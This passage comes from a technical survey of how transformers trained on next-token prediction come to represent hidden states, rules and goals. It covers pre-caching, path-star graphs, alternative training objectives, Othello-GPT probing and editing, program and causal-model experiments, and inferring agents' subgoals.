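Positions before $i$ have no access to $r$, so they contribute only to the shared part. When we add the three lines, the stop-gradient terms cancel and leave the ordinary gradient $\sum_j \nabla L_j$, so the three routes account for the whole training signal.

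Direct learning is enough for a model to represent a goal that affects every step, like the door in the corridor. Pre-caching and circuit sharing matter when the goal does not yet affect the next token.

### Closing the routes

Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on sequences of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of three. The first ten tokens are random, so the best prediction at each position is always a probability of one third for each of the three tokens. In the Majority task, the last ten tokens all repeat the most frequent token from the first ten, with ties broken at random. The network therefore needs the running majority to predict the second half of the sequence, though it doesn't help predict the first.

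In Conditioned Majority, the last ten tokens repeat whichever token most often came right after an "A". A two-layer transformer can solve this by using its first layer to mark every token that follows an "A" and its second layer to count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next token in the random half.

The researchers then removed pre-caching with myopic training, which stops gradients from flowing back through attention into earlier positions. They removed circuit sharing by giving the two halves of the sequence separate parameters. In the random half, linear probes for the running majority and the mark did worst when both were removed, and restoring either one improved them. Without pre-caching, the networks could not learn Conditioned Majority at all. No position needs the mark to predict its own next token, so circuit sharing has no useful computation to spread.

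For a more complex case, Rofin and colleagues used Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random games written as lists of moves. Earlier work had found that such networks represent the board. Rofin and colleagues called an occupied square useful at a given moment if flipping its disc would change which next moves are legal, and useless otherwise.

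Here they measured the routes instead of closing them. They fitted a probe direction $w$ to the finished network, with parameters $\theta^*$, and then repeated the training run from the same starting point with the same data in the same order. At each step they calculated how much each part of the update reduced the mismatch

$$R=\tfrac12\left(\langle w,r_\theta\rangle-\langle w,r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2$$

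between the probe's reading at that point and its final reading. The sum over training is the influence of that route, and a positive number means that the route helped to build the feature. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
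| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as the theory predicts, and most of the remaining influence comes from circuit sharing. A square that doesn't matter for this move will matter for some other move, and the parameters that track it for that move also track it for this one. The probes could read useless squares, but less accurately than useful ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The intervals come from one trained network, 16 central squares and every fourth move, so they don't measure how much the balance would vary between training runs.

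By the same reasoning, a network that needs information about a goal at some positions should also carry it, more weakly, at others. A probe could therefore find this information at positions where it does not help predict the next token.

### How much of this happens in language?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term pre-caching and the method of myopic training. It contrasts pre-caching with a simpler explanation, called breadcrumbs, in which the features that best predict the next token may happen to be the ones that later positions need. Myopic training can produce breadcrumbs but does not reward pre-caching, so the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training measures how much pre-caching contributes.

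In their synthetic task, a two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers. Usually it must output the current number, but with probability $p$ it must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrives is far easier than computing ten at once. With $p=0.01$, any given sine has only about a 10% chance of being needed. Ordinary training still produced a network that computed the sines in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

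Results differed on natural text, where Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a network that could not look at earlier positions. Myopic training thus kept 94% of the benefit of context. In a second set of experiments, on models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, though these models had all begun with ordinary training. Because the passages were only 64 tokens long, neither set of experiments could detect preparation for something hundreds of tokens away.

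Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in small four-layer models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Differences in data and length of training may explain the discrepancy, but it is a reason not to conclude from Wu and colleagues' result that only large models pre-cache. The models' representations of parts of speech and grammatical relations didn't depend on pre-caching, but it did influence their representation of how far into the story a token lay. Since the models saw only random excerpts, they had to infer this position from the content. Of the features tested, it is the closest to a stage in someone's plan.

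Researchers can often read the next few tokens from a language model's current activations, but this is weak evidence that the model prepared for them. Rofin and colleagues removed thousands of features one at a time from Gemma 2, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, and compared each feature's effect on the immediate prediction with its effect on later ones. The features that contributed most to reading tokens up to five places ahead tended to be those that mainly affected the immediate prediction. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, in which features that the model computes to predict the next token also happen to carry information about later ones.

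### The path-star graph

All three routes provide a signal only if some prediction depends on the feature and no simpler method would work without it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a task in which a simpler method is nearly always available.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish two criticisms of next-token prediction. The familiar one is that small errors accumulate when a model generates text from its own output. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing a mistake. This criticism assumes the model has learned to predict each token well. Their second criticism is that training itself can fail because of teacher forcing, in which the network always sees the true earlier tokens of the answer, even where it would have got them wrong.

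A graph has node 12 at its centre and two arms, 12→40→7→55 and 12→83→29→61. The prompt lists the six edges in random order, followed by the start, 12, and the goal, 55. The correct answer is 12, 40, 7, 55. Once 40 is visible, the network can find the next node by looking for the only edge that leads out of 40, and it can repeat this to the end without using the goal. It needs to look ahead only when choosing between 40 and 83.

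Even that choice is easy to work out backwards. The edge into 55 comes from 7, the edge into 7 comes from 40, and the edge into 40 comes from the start. But Bachmann and Nagarajan found that networks trained on 200,000 such graphs fitted the training data perfectly and then picked an arm at random on new graphs of the same shape, so their accuracy with $d$ arms was about $1/d$. This held for small transformers, for a pretrained GPT-2 and for Mamba, which has a different design.

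Two checks support Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. When they gave the networks a random first node, the networks followed the arm from that node almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. When they trained networks to write the path in reverse, so that each step had only one possible answer, even small networks trained from scratch learned the task.

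In a graph with five arms, guessing the first node adds 2.3 bits of loss on every problem. A full solution would remove that loss, but a partial solution does not reduce it. A network that traces the path back correctly for all steps but one still ends up at an arbitrary node. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proved that once a network has perfected the cheat, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity. Parity is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and it is notoriously hard for gradient-based training because changing any single bit reverses the answer.

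Pre-caching does not help here. The losses on 7 and 55 send gradients back to the position where the network must choose 40. But the network can already predict 7 and 55 by following edges, so these gradients do not train it to compute the route at the earlier position.

Later work has confirmed the failure and narrowed its scope. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) again found accuracy stuck at $1/d$ for ordinary next-token training. But Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, showed that networks can learn the task with teacher forcing in alternative settings. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the task as "a minimal textbook adversarial example to next-token learning". That seems right, because the task proves that the objective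 can fail but is a poor guide to how often it does.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the most informative variant, which replaces the star with a binary tree. The tree branches at every node along the path, so the previous node no longer determines the next. On a star with two arms, the accuracy of next-token training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. On the tree, it rose with more data and larger networks. Next-token training alone can therefore teach a model to look ahead when the shortcut is gone.

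The path-star task also differs from inferring a hidden goal because its goal is stated, and the network fails to work out the consequences before the first step. A network inferring a shopper's occasion must instead work out the goal from the items it sees, and teacher forcing helps by supplying the true items. The risk with hidden goals is the shortcut from the corridor example, in which a network may use only the last step or two.

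### Changing the objective

Several alternative objectives remove the shortcut while leaving the training sequences the same. In multi-token prediction, the network must predict the next $k$ tokens from the same position:

$$L=-\frac1T\sum_t\frac1k\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_{1:t})$$

Here $p_m$ is the output of a separate final stage for the token $m$ places ahead. After training, the model can discard the extra stages and generate one token at a time, as usual. With $k=2$ and 500,000 examples, the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' networks on the two-armed star rose from 50% to 100%. They explain the improvement by analyzing a small version, in which the second output must predict the end node without the node before it as input. This trains the first layer to attend to the end node, and the second layer can then follow the edge backwards. On a logic puzzle that asks for true or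 false values satisfying a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% with $k=7$.

Hu and colleagues' belief state transformer has one encoder that reads the start of a sequence and another that reads the end. It uses both to predict the token after the start and the token before the end. When the model generates text, the second encoder receives an empty ending. The model solved all three kinds of star graph they tried, which had two arms of five nodes, five arms of five, and two arms of twenty. Predicting the whole path at once worked only on the first kind. Removing either the second encoder or the previous-token objective reduced accuracy to chance.

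Hu and colleagues proved that perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that a network's final vector is a belief state, and that multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee it either. In the process of 0, 1 and a random digit, for example, a network could give "01" and "10" the same final vector and still predict the next token perfectly. For multi-token prediction, suppose that one history leads to 00 or 11 with equal probability, and another to 01 or 10 with equal probability. After either history, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that predicts the two digits separately doesn't need to distinguish the histories. The belief state transformer, at its optimum, must distinguish them because it has to predict one digit given the other.

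*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a second loss, called next-latent prediction, to the next-token loss. It trains a small extra network to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. If both predictions are perfect, the current vector must be a belief state, meaning that it contains enough information to compute the probabilities of any continuation. The vector gives the probabilities of the next token, and the vector and that token together give the next vector, so the same two steps can be repeated to the end of the sequence.

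The next-token loss is essential to that argument. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, points out that a network can reduce the error in predicting its next vector to zero by making every vector the same, but it can then predict tokens only from how common each one is. Predicting vectors recovers the right token probabilities if the vectors contain enough information to determine those probabilities and a suitable output stage reads it. Conversely, Hong proved that a network with perfect next-token predictions can carry a component that its output stage ignores. If that component drifts at random, running the network forward on its own predicted vectors produces an error that grows in proportion to the number of steps and that the next-token loss cannot detect.

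In experiments with 200,000 graphs, models trained with next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of path-star problems, even with seven arms of seven nodes, where the belief state transformer began to fail. The same study compared the objectives on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and on ordinary web text. For the text comparison, it trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The table shows results for the versions that look one step further ahead than usual. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so lower is better.

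| Objective | Countdown accuracy | Perplexity on web text | Average on language benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.1% | 10.52 | 58.82% |
| Multi-token | 39.2% | 10.90 | 58.73% |
| Belief state transformer | 42.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Next-latent | 54.8% | 10.83 | 58.79% |

On Countdown, looking eight steps ahead raised multi-token prediction to 57.3% and next-latent prediction to 58.7%. But these gains depend on the set-up. Huang and colleagues used their own version of the puzzle and reported 60.3% for next-token training and only 64.9% for their best multi-token network.

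The models train on the same sequences and generate text in the same way once trained, so a gain on these puzzles means that next-token training failed to learn something that the data contained and a transformer could have used. Failing to find a goal in a network trained only to predict the next token is therefore no evidence that the goal couldn't be inferred from the data. As with the grid walkers, networks that predict equally well can also differ internally. On simulated taxi routes through Manhattan, the next-token and next-latent networks both chose a legal turn every time, but the effective dimension of their final vectors was about 160 for the next-token network and 53 for the next-latent one.

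Training a network to predict further ahead can also distort what it learns. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to find routes on random graphs. When different routes had reached the same point and had the same destination, predicting four tokens instead of one made their vectors more alike (their similarity rose from 0.29 to 0.44). But it also roughly quadrupled the probability of illegal shortcuts, from 0.000027 to 0.00010, and cut the total probability of legal moves from 0.995 to 0.985. Their explanation is that the extra loss rewards reaching the right future without constraining the steps in between. Adding a loss that ties the predictions to the network's actual later vectors reduced the probability of shortcuts to 0.000063.

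On web text, the alternatives gained almost nothing, and plain next-token training had the lowest perplexity. This may be because ordinary writing seldom has the structure of a path-star graph, in which one early choice depends on a long calculation and every later token reveals the answer. But the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions, which require little planning, so they could easily miss a difference in how the models represent distant goals.

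## Small-model experiments: recovering unstated rules

Researchers who write the program that generates a network's training data know exactly which rules and states the data leave out, and can look for them inside the trained network. The best-studied case is Othello. Other experiments use mixtures of games, computer programs and systems of cause and effect.

### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips all the trapped discs, so a single move can change discs on the far side of the board.

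In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no board, colours, rules or information about which squares were neighbours.

On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

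They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than 27 to 29% on an untrained network. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, was wrong only 1.7% of the time when trained on activations after the seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on the untrained network, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

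To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer because the network would otherwise partly restore the original board. They then compared the edited board's legal moves with an equal number of the network's top predictions, counting both legal moves that were missing from the predictions and illegal moves that were included. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

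The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A list of which moves tend to follow which would not help there, because no sequence in the training data leads to such a board.

The training signal from later moves also matters. When Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching in a smaller Othello network, training became less stable, the network predicted moves less well, and probes recovered much less of the board.

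### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues probed for the wrong labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move or the opponent.

Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The network represents

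$$m = c\,t$$

On black's turns $m$ equals $c$, and on white's turns it equals $-c$. The relation between $m$ and the colour is therefore inconsistent across turns, and a linear probe trained on all of them can't recover the colour from $m$. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ with whose turn it is, which explains why such probes succeeded earlier.

Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when each square was labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", against about 75% with black and white labels. Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

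The new labels also made editing much simpler. Instead of searching for a suitable change, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed multiple of the probe's own direction $w$ to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02. This is better evidence than the original edits, which searched through activations and might have found an unnatural pattern that happens to produce the desired moves. Adding one vector is much less likely to do that.

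To track which squares on the board are empty, the network only has to check whether each square's token has appeared, because a square stays filled once someone plays there. The first attention layer does this, and a probe can then identify empty squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) attend only to the mover's own earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped.

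A probe can sometimes read the board from a network that doesn't use it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of the Othello network and found that a linear probe could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of a larger one. But editing the board representation in the one-layer network did not have the expected effect on its moves. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved much like the original. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout.

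### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can't work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, because each layer runs only once per prediction. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a full game would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight.

Later work suggests that OthelloGPT combines many local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Lin and colleagues found the year before. One neuron in an early layer roughly implements the rule that if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. The rule is often right, because the move may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But it doesn't check the discs' colours, so it is sometimes wrong and other neurons have to correct it.

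Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from the board and the latest move, using at most four yes-or-no questions. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond when a particular line of discs makes a particular move legal.

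Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such line. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made it legal, compared with 0.76% where a different line did. The neurons evidently do what the trees describe, but the probability usually didn't fall that far without them, so the network must have other ways of predicting the move.

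The network may also predict legal moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first got every square right. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Even then, editing the network's internal representation of the board changed its predictions, leaving an average of 0.112 errors.

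Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction. Linear probes also separated legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that only the opponent could make. The activations therefore contain information about the rules as well as the board, but Cao and colleagues have not tested whether changing that information changes the network's moves.

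A collection of local rules could still count as a world model. The rules of Othello are themselves conditions on lines of discs, so a network that has to check every square at once could reasonably have separate neurons for separate lines. The editing results hold however the network computes the board. But local rules can fail in unusual positions where a general procedure would not. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) seems right to treat Othello-GPT as having a world model that exists alongside brittle heuristics and explains only part of the network's behaviour.

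### Inferring which rules apply

In these experiments every game follows the same rules, so the network can build them into its parameters and only has to infer the board from the moves. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) instead trained networks on mixtures of two games that have different rules but use the same tokens.

In one mixture, half the games were ordinary Othello and half were a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The same opening moves are often legal in both games but lead to different boards, and no token identifies the game. The best prediction is again a weighted average over hidden causes. It takes the probability of each game given the moves so far and divides it equally among that game's legal next moves. The network came close to this ideal. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing uniformly and 1 is perfect, it scored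 0.99 on ordinary Othello and 0.98 on the variant.

Chawla and colleagues trained probes to estimate the probability of each game from the activations. In the first four layers, the probes did no better than a baseline given only the list of moves. From the fifth layer on, they were about 90% accurate. The two games shared most of the board representation, and a vector from a probe trained on one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as a vector from that game's own probe. A separate group of components encoded the squares where the two games differed and used that information to identify which rules applied.

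Steering this group of components changed the rules the network followed. Chawla and colleagues measured this using moves that are legal in only one of the games. Before steering, 0.48 of the probability on these moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Steering in one direction raised this share to 0.68, and steering in the other lowered it to 0.01. Steering a different attention head in the same layer had no effect. The hidden game therefore passes both the probing and intervention tests.

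The network did not always represent both possible boards well. In another variant, a move removes the trapped discs, and players may place a disc next to any of their own. Random games of this variant soon include a move that is illegal in ordinary Othello, so Chawla and colleagues expected only about 19 of the 20 million training games to remain ambiguous at move 10. Representing the variant's board well in ambiguous games would therefore almost never have lowered the training loss. When the researchers tested the network on such sequences, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with about 67%.

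A third mixture combined ordinary Othello with a copy in which every square had a different name. The network's representations of the two boards appeared unrelated until they were aligned with a single rotation at each layer. The directions for corresponding squares then had a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way, showing that the network had learned the same board separately for each set of names.

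### Tracking what a program does

Othello-GPT has to track the results of moves. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) asked whether a network also tracks the results of commands in a computer program. They used Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid.

Each training example gave five pairs of grids, showing a robot's world before and after the same program ran, followed by the program itself, which had six to ten commands. The commands moved the robot forward, turned it left or right, or made it put down or pick up a marker. The goal was therefore stated as the second grid in each pair, but the examples never showed where the robot was between commands. After training on 500,000 such programs, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

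Jin and Rinard probed the network's activations as it wrote each program, testing for the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe scored 63.2% on the three combined, and the most flexible probe scored 82.3%. In the first half of training, the network mostly wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% were correct. In the second half, the probe scores and the share of correct programs rose together.

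The activations may contain only the starting grids and the commands, and the probe may have learned to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations but changed what the commands meant. In one version they swapped left and right, and in the other they reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the changed commands. If the activations held only the grids and commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones.

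| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe scored higher with the real meanings than with the altered ones, which is evidence that the network, and not just the probe, had computed part of the meaning. But swapping left and right lowered the two-layer probe's score by only 1.7 points, so most of that score doesn't depend on the network having the right meanings. A small drop is expected anyway, because the new path is largely a mirror image of the real one. Reassigning all five commands lowers the score more, but the comparison is less even because four of the commands then turn the robot, instead of two. That may make the robot's direction harder to predict whatever the activations contain.

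Jin and Rinard call this method an intervention, but it changes the probe's labels, not the network. It therefore gives evidence that the network represents the robot's state, but doesn't test whether the network uses that representation to choose commands.

They also looked for the robot's future states in the network, because finding them would suggest that it had prepared commands it hadn't yet written. The results were weak. Two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. One command ahead, it scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% for that assumption.

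### Answering questions about what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively observed data can learn associations but not causes. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested this with small structural causal models, which are sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. Theirs had four variables:

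$$V_j = U_j + w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}V_i$$

$U_j$ is a small random disturbance. Each of the ten weights $w$ is −1, 0 or 1, so there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible models.

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose $V_2$ equals $V_1$ plus a disturbance, and we observe $V_1 = 1$ and $V_2 = 1.2$. The disturbance must have been 0.2, so if $V_1$ had been 2, $V_2$ would have been 2.2. Answering the question requires knowing both the equation and the disturbance on that occasion.

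Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a transformer on two kinds of text in an invented language. One kind gave sample values from a model, often after someone had fixed one or two of its variables. The other gave counterfactual questions with their answers. Each text began with an arbitrary four-letter code for its model but never gave that model's weights. For 1,000 of the models, the transformer saw sample values but no counterfactual questions.

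On those 1,000 models, the network's answers were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for always giving the average answer. The network can't have memorized these answers. As Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude, it must have worked out each model's structure from the samples and combined that structure with an inference method learned from other models.

Linear probes only partly recovered the weights. At layer 7, accuracy ranged from 100% for one weight to 45% for another, compared with 33% by chance. Since the network's answers were nearly exact, it must have had information about the weights that these probes could not read. In one example, Butkus and Kriegeskorte changed the activations so that the probe read one weight as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to the correct ones for a model with the new weight.

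This is good evidence against the claim that a prediction objective prevents a network from learning causes. It doesn't show that passively observing the variables would have been enough, because the training text described experiments and contained thousands of worked counterfactuals. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that ordinary writing also contains experiments and counterfactuals. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks, and then reasons about what will happen if she eats the cake.

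### Shuffled data as a control

A probe can do better on a trained network than on an untrained one and still be detecting something much simpler than a world state. A small study from 2026 illustrates this with seven kinds of sequence, including Othello games, Bach's music, flight records and routes through cities. It is a forum post by a single author, and its Othello network chose a legal move only 82% of the time, so its figures deserve less weight than those in the papers above. But its controls are unusually thorough, and the author published two sets of predictions before training the networks they were about.

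For each kind of sequence, the author trained one network on the real data and two on shuffled versions. Shuffling tokens within each sequence destroys their order but preserves which tokens occur together, while shuffling them across the whole data set destroys both. For the flight records, the author transplanted activations from one flight into another and measured how far the predictions shifted towards the new phase of flight, such as climbing or descending. The effect was 0.47 after training on real data, 0.31 after training on data shuffled within each flight, and zero after training on data shuffled across flights. About two-thirds of the effect could thus come from which tokens tend to occur together.

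The network trained on city routes learned some geography, but most of it is a fixed fact about each street junction, not a state worked out from the journey. Probes located junctions on a map of London, Manhattan or Boston with an accuracy more than 50 percentage points above that for an untrained network, and shuffling tokens across the data set almost eliminated this advantage. However, the total transplant effect was 0.94, of which 0.74 came from the tokens' stored vectors, before any layer had processed the route. Neighbouring junctions appear in the same routes, so training gives them similar vectors. Stored vectors can't explain the Othello board in this way, because the token for a square is always the same, while the colour of its disc depends on the rest of the game.

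The author hypothesized that a network represents a feature only if it needs the feature to predict the next token. In a maze, the next step depends on the current position and the destination, so the author predicted that a probe for the starting point would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on the untrained one. It scored 0.15 higher.

The author then revised the hypothesis to allow for attention carrying distinctive early tokens forward. In records of requests to a web server, the revised hypothesis correctly predicted that the size of the first response would remain readable. But the author also predicted that a running count of large responses, which the network can't simply copy from an earlier token, would be absent. The probe still beat the untrained network by 0.22 after a correction for position in the sequence. Circuit sharing is one possible explanation, but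 the study did not test it. Rofin and colleagues found circuit sharing to be the main source of apparently useless Othello squares.

### Legal moves and players' aims

The experiments on Othello, mixed rules and causal models leave little doubt that next-token training can produce usable representations of unstated states and rules. Whether it can also produce a representation of a player's aim is a separate question, and the random Othello games have no aims to infer. If a program picks uniformly at random among $k$ legal moves, the lowest possible expected loss is $\log k$. A network achieves this by giving every legal move the same probability, so information about the player could not lower the loss further.

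Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, whose players were trying to win. Its top prediction was illegal more often, 5.17% of the time, and even the flexible probes misclassified at least 9.4% of squares. To see what each network's predictions depended on, they edited one square at a time and measured the change in the probability of the top move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal were almost the only ones that mattered. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

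Even so, the championship network didn't need to represent winning as a goal. All its players wanted to win, so training could build the effects of that goal into the parameters, just as it builds in rules that never change. Chawla and colleagues had to vary the rules to make inferring them useful for prediction. To test whether a network infers anything about the players, researchers need sequences from players who differ in their goals or, as in collections of chess games, in skill.

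## Small-model experiments: recovering the hidden goal or skill of an agent

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song, 2018) was an early study of whether a network can infer what agents want. It trained a network designed for that purpose to predict how simulated agents would move around a grid, from their observed behaviour alone. The network learned to model several kinds of agent and passed a simple test of recognizing that an agent can have a false belief. But the study doesn't show whether an ordinary next-token predictor, which isn't designed to model agents, would learn anything similar. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this, and their experiment is the most direct evidence on the central question.

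### Agents that visit coloured squares

Kobayashi and colleagues simulated agents on a 7×7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. Each task is a list of colours to visit in order, and stepping on any other colour ends the run. The colours always come in the same four pairs, which form subgoals A, B, C and D. Subgoal A, for example, might be to visit red and then blue. Each of the 16 training tasks consists of three subgoals in order, such as A, C, B.

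The program places the squares, the walls and the agent at random at the start of each run. A running count of steps was enough in the corridor example, but it fails here because the same subgoal lies in a different direction in each run and a wall may block the path.

A six-layer transformer received the layout and the agent's position at each step, but no task description, subgoal labels or rewards. Training minimized

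$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t}\Big[-\ln p_\theta(a_t\mid o_{1:t})-\lambda\,\ln p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t})\Big]$$

summed over all the recorded runs. Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the network receives at that step, and $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction of the next observation counts. In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot took the place of the grid agent, and a recurrent network had to predict the forces at its eight joints. That world had only four colours, each of which was a subgoal by itself.

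### Reading the subgoal

The researchers trained linear probes to predict the grid agent's current subgoal from the residual stream. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers, compared with about 25% for guessing, and jumped to about 50% around the middle of the network. The probability that the probe gave to the correct subgoal also rose as the agent's moves provided more evidence, as the posterior over hidden goals should. In networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, accuracy fell again close to the output.

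These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because an observer who knew the training tasks could often guess the subgoal from the last coloured square the agent stepped on, ignoring the rest of its path. If that square was the first of a pair, the subgoal must be the other one. If it completed a pair, the 16 tasks leave only two possible subgoals, so a guess is right half the time. Before the agent reaches any colour, a guess is right a quarter of the time. If every leg takes equally long, this observer is right 71% of the time.

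An accuracy of 50% is therefore not enough to show that the network infers the subgoal from the agent's direction of travel. The probes also missed information that was available in the input. The network may not have kept it in the vector at the current step, or may have kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Kobayashi and colleagues did not probe an untrained network for comparison. The least trained one they probed had already had 16,000 training steps.

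### Making the network pursue a subgoal

The interventions are better evidence. The researchers froze the network and trained a separate controller for each subgoal $g$. A controller is a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the residual-stream vector $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)}e$$

They used subgoal labels to train one controller for each subgoal, so that it improved the network's predictions of agents pursuing that subgoal. They then had the network choose the moves and switched the controllers on one after another.

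The grid test was the sequence A, B, C, D, A, B, which is twice as long as any training task and contains only transitions that never occurred in training. For example, after finishing A, agents in the training tasks went to C or D but never to B. Kobayashi and colleagues report a "high success rate" on the new tasks when they activated the right controllers in the right order. Without controllers, the pretrained networks would complete such a task about once in a million attempts, because they mostly reproduce sequences like those in the training data.

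Each controller makes a linear change to one vector, which can't compute a route around walls, so the rest of the network must already have been able to turn a subgoal into a series of moves. Consistent with this, the controllers worked best near the middle of the network, where several layers remain to compute the moves.

Kobayashi and colleagues show that a linear change can direct the network to a subgoal and that a probe can partly read the subgoal. They trained the controllers separately from the probes, however, so their results do not establish that both involve the same internal variable. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues edited an Othello model's representation of the board by adding the probe's own direction to the residual stream, so they changed the same information they read.

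### Finding subgoals without labels

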